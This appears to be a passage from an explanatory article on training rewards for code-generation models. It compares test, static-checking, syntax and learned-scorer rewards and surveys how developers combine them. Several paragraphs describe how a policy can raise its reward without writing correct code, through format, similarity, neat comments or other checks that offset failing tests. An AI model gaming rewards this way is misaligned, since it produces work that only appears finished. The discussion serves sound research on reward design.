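Both experiments are still a warning that a scorer that improves selection can seriously damage a policy when used as a training reward. A developer should therefore try the scorer in a short training run and check the policy with independent tests before relying on it.

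### Simple checks can also raise scores

A reward can improve a policy even if it cannot detect subtle bugs. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared a test-based reward with four simpler ones: the answer's format, the code's syntax, the code's similarity to a reference solution, and static checking, which analyses a program for faults without running it. The study did not include a learned scorer.

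They trained four coding models with seven or eight billion weights on the hard part of Zeng and colleagues' dataset. Two of the models write code from left to right. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion language models, which start with hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps. The table averages the results on HumanEval, MBPP, the versions of both with extra tests, and LiveCodeBench, in percent:

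| Model | Before training | Static checking | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.1 | 70.0 | 72.6 |
| Seed-Coder | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| DiffuCoder | 53.9 | 55.5 | 52.2 |
| Dream-Coder | 58.8 | 61.4 | 59.4 |

The test reward worked best for Qwen2.5-Coder, while static checking worked best for the two diffusion models. The two rewards were effectively tied for Seed-Coder. Most differences were small, and the test reward again used tests written by a language model, so the study doesn't show that static checking would beat good tests.

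An ordinary static checker would not catch the `>` bug, because `x > k` is valid code that is wrong only for this task. If training with such a checker can raise a model's benchmark scores, then higher scores are weak evidence that a reward detects such bugs. Some of the improvement from learned scorers may also come from teaching the policy to write complete, well-formed programs. CodeScaler still beat Skywork when both had the same syntax safeguards, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

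The simplest rewards could also hurt performance. Rewarding valid syntax alone lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score from 65.2% to 49.4%. Combining the format and test rewards lowered it to 47.6%, although either reward alone left it at 59% or more. Introducing the rewards one at a time, from format to syntax, static checking and finally tests, avoided most of this loss. DiffuCoder then scored 64.6% on HumanEval and matched or beat its starting score on MBPP and LiveCodeBench.

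Combining rewards therefore doesn't always help, and how a developer combines them matters. Shum and colleagues' formula keeps the scorer's output from outweighing the test results. A plain sum doesn't guarantee this, because a program that fails the tests can make up for the missing test reward by doing well on the other checks.

Static analysis also saved training time for the models that write from left to right. Running tests roughly doubled their training time compared with format and syntax checks, while static analysis added little. For the diffusion models, generating the code took most of the time, so the choice of reward affected training time much less.

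### What developers have used

Systems published in 2025 mostly rely on running code to compute training rewards. SWE-RM (Shum and colleagues) lists Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among the models that learned from execution-based rewards for coding agents. But some of the SWE-RM team work for Alibaba's Qwen group, which develops Qwen3-Coder, so at least one large developer was also experimenting with learned rewards.

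The survey by Masud and colleagues, which covers papers up to December 2025, describes several ways to divide scoring between tests and other methods. DeepSWE trains its policy with tests and uses learned verifiers only to select among finished attempts. This limits the damage from a verifier's scoring error, because the policy never learns from it. SWE-RL rewards a repair for its similarity to an existing one, without running the repair. This takes little compute, but a correct repair written in a different way can earn a lower reward than a faulty one that resembles the existing repair.

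Another method, Posterior-GRPO, gives a learned reward for the quality of the policy's reasoning, but only if the program passes its tests. Masud and colleagues recommend this arrangement for qualities that tests can't measure, because good-looking reasoning then can't make up for a failing program.

The same arrangement could help with subtle bugs. Suppose the tests for the counting function never include an element equal to k. The correct version and the `>` version both pass, but a scorer that detects the difference can give the correct one a higher reward. If the scorer doesn't detect it, training is no worse than with tests alone, unless the scorer gives the `>` version a higher reward for some other reason, such as neater comments.

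Some coding tasks can't be scored with tests. In code completion, the model often writes a fragment that can't run by itself, so developers reward similarity to the original code or train a model to predict that similarity. Because these rewards compare the fragment with a single known answer, they can heavily penalise a correct alternative, but they would barely penalise a line whose only error is a wrong `>`.
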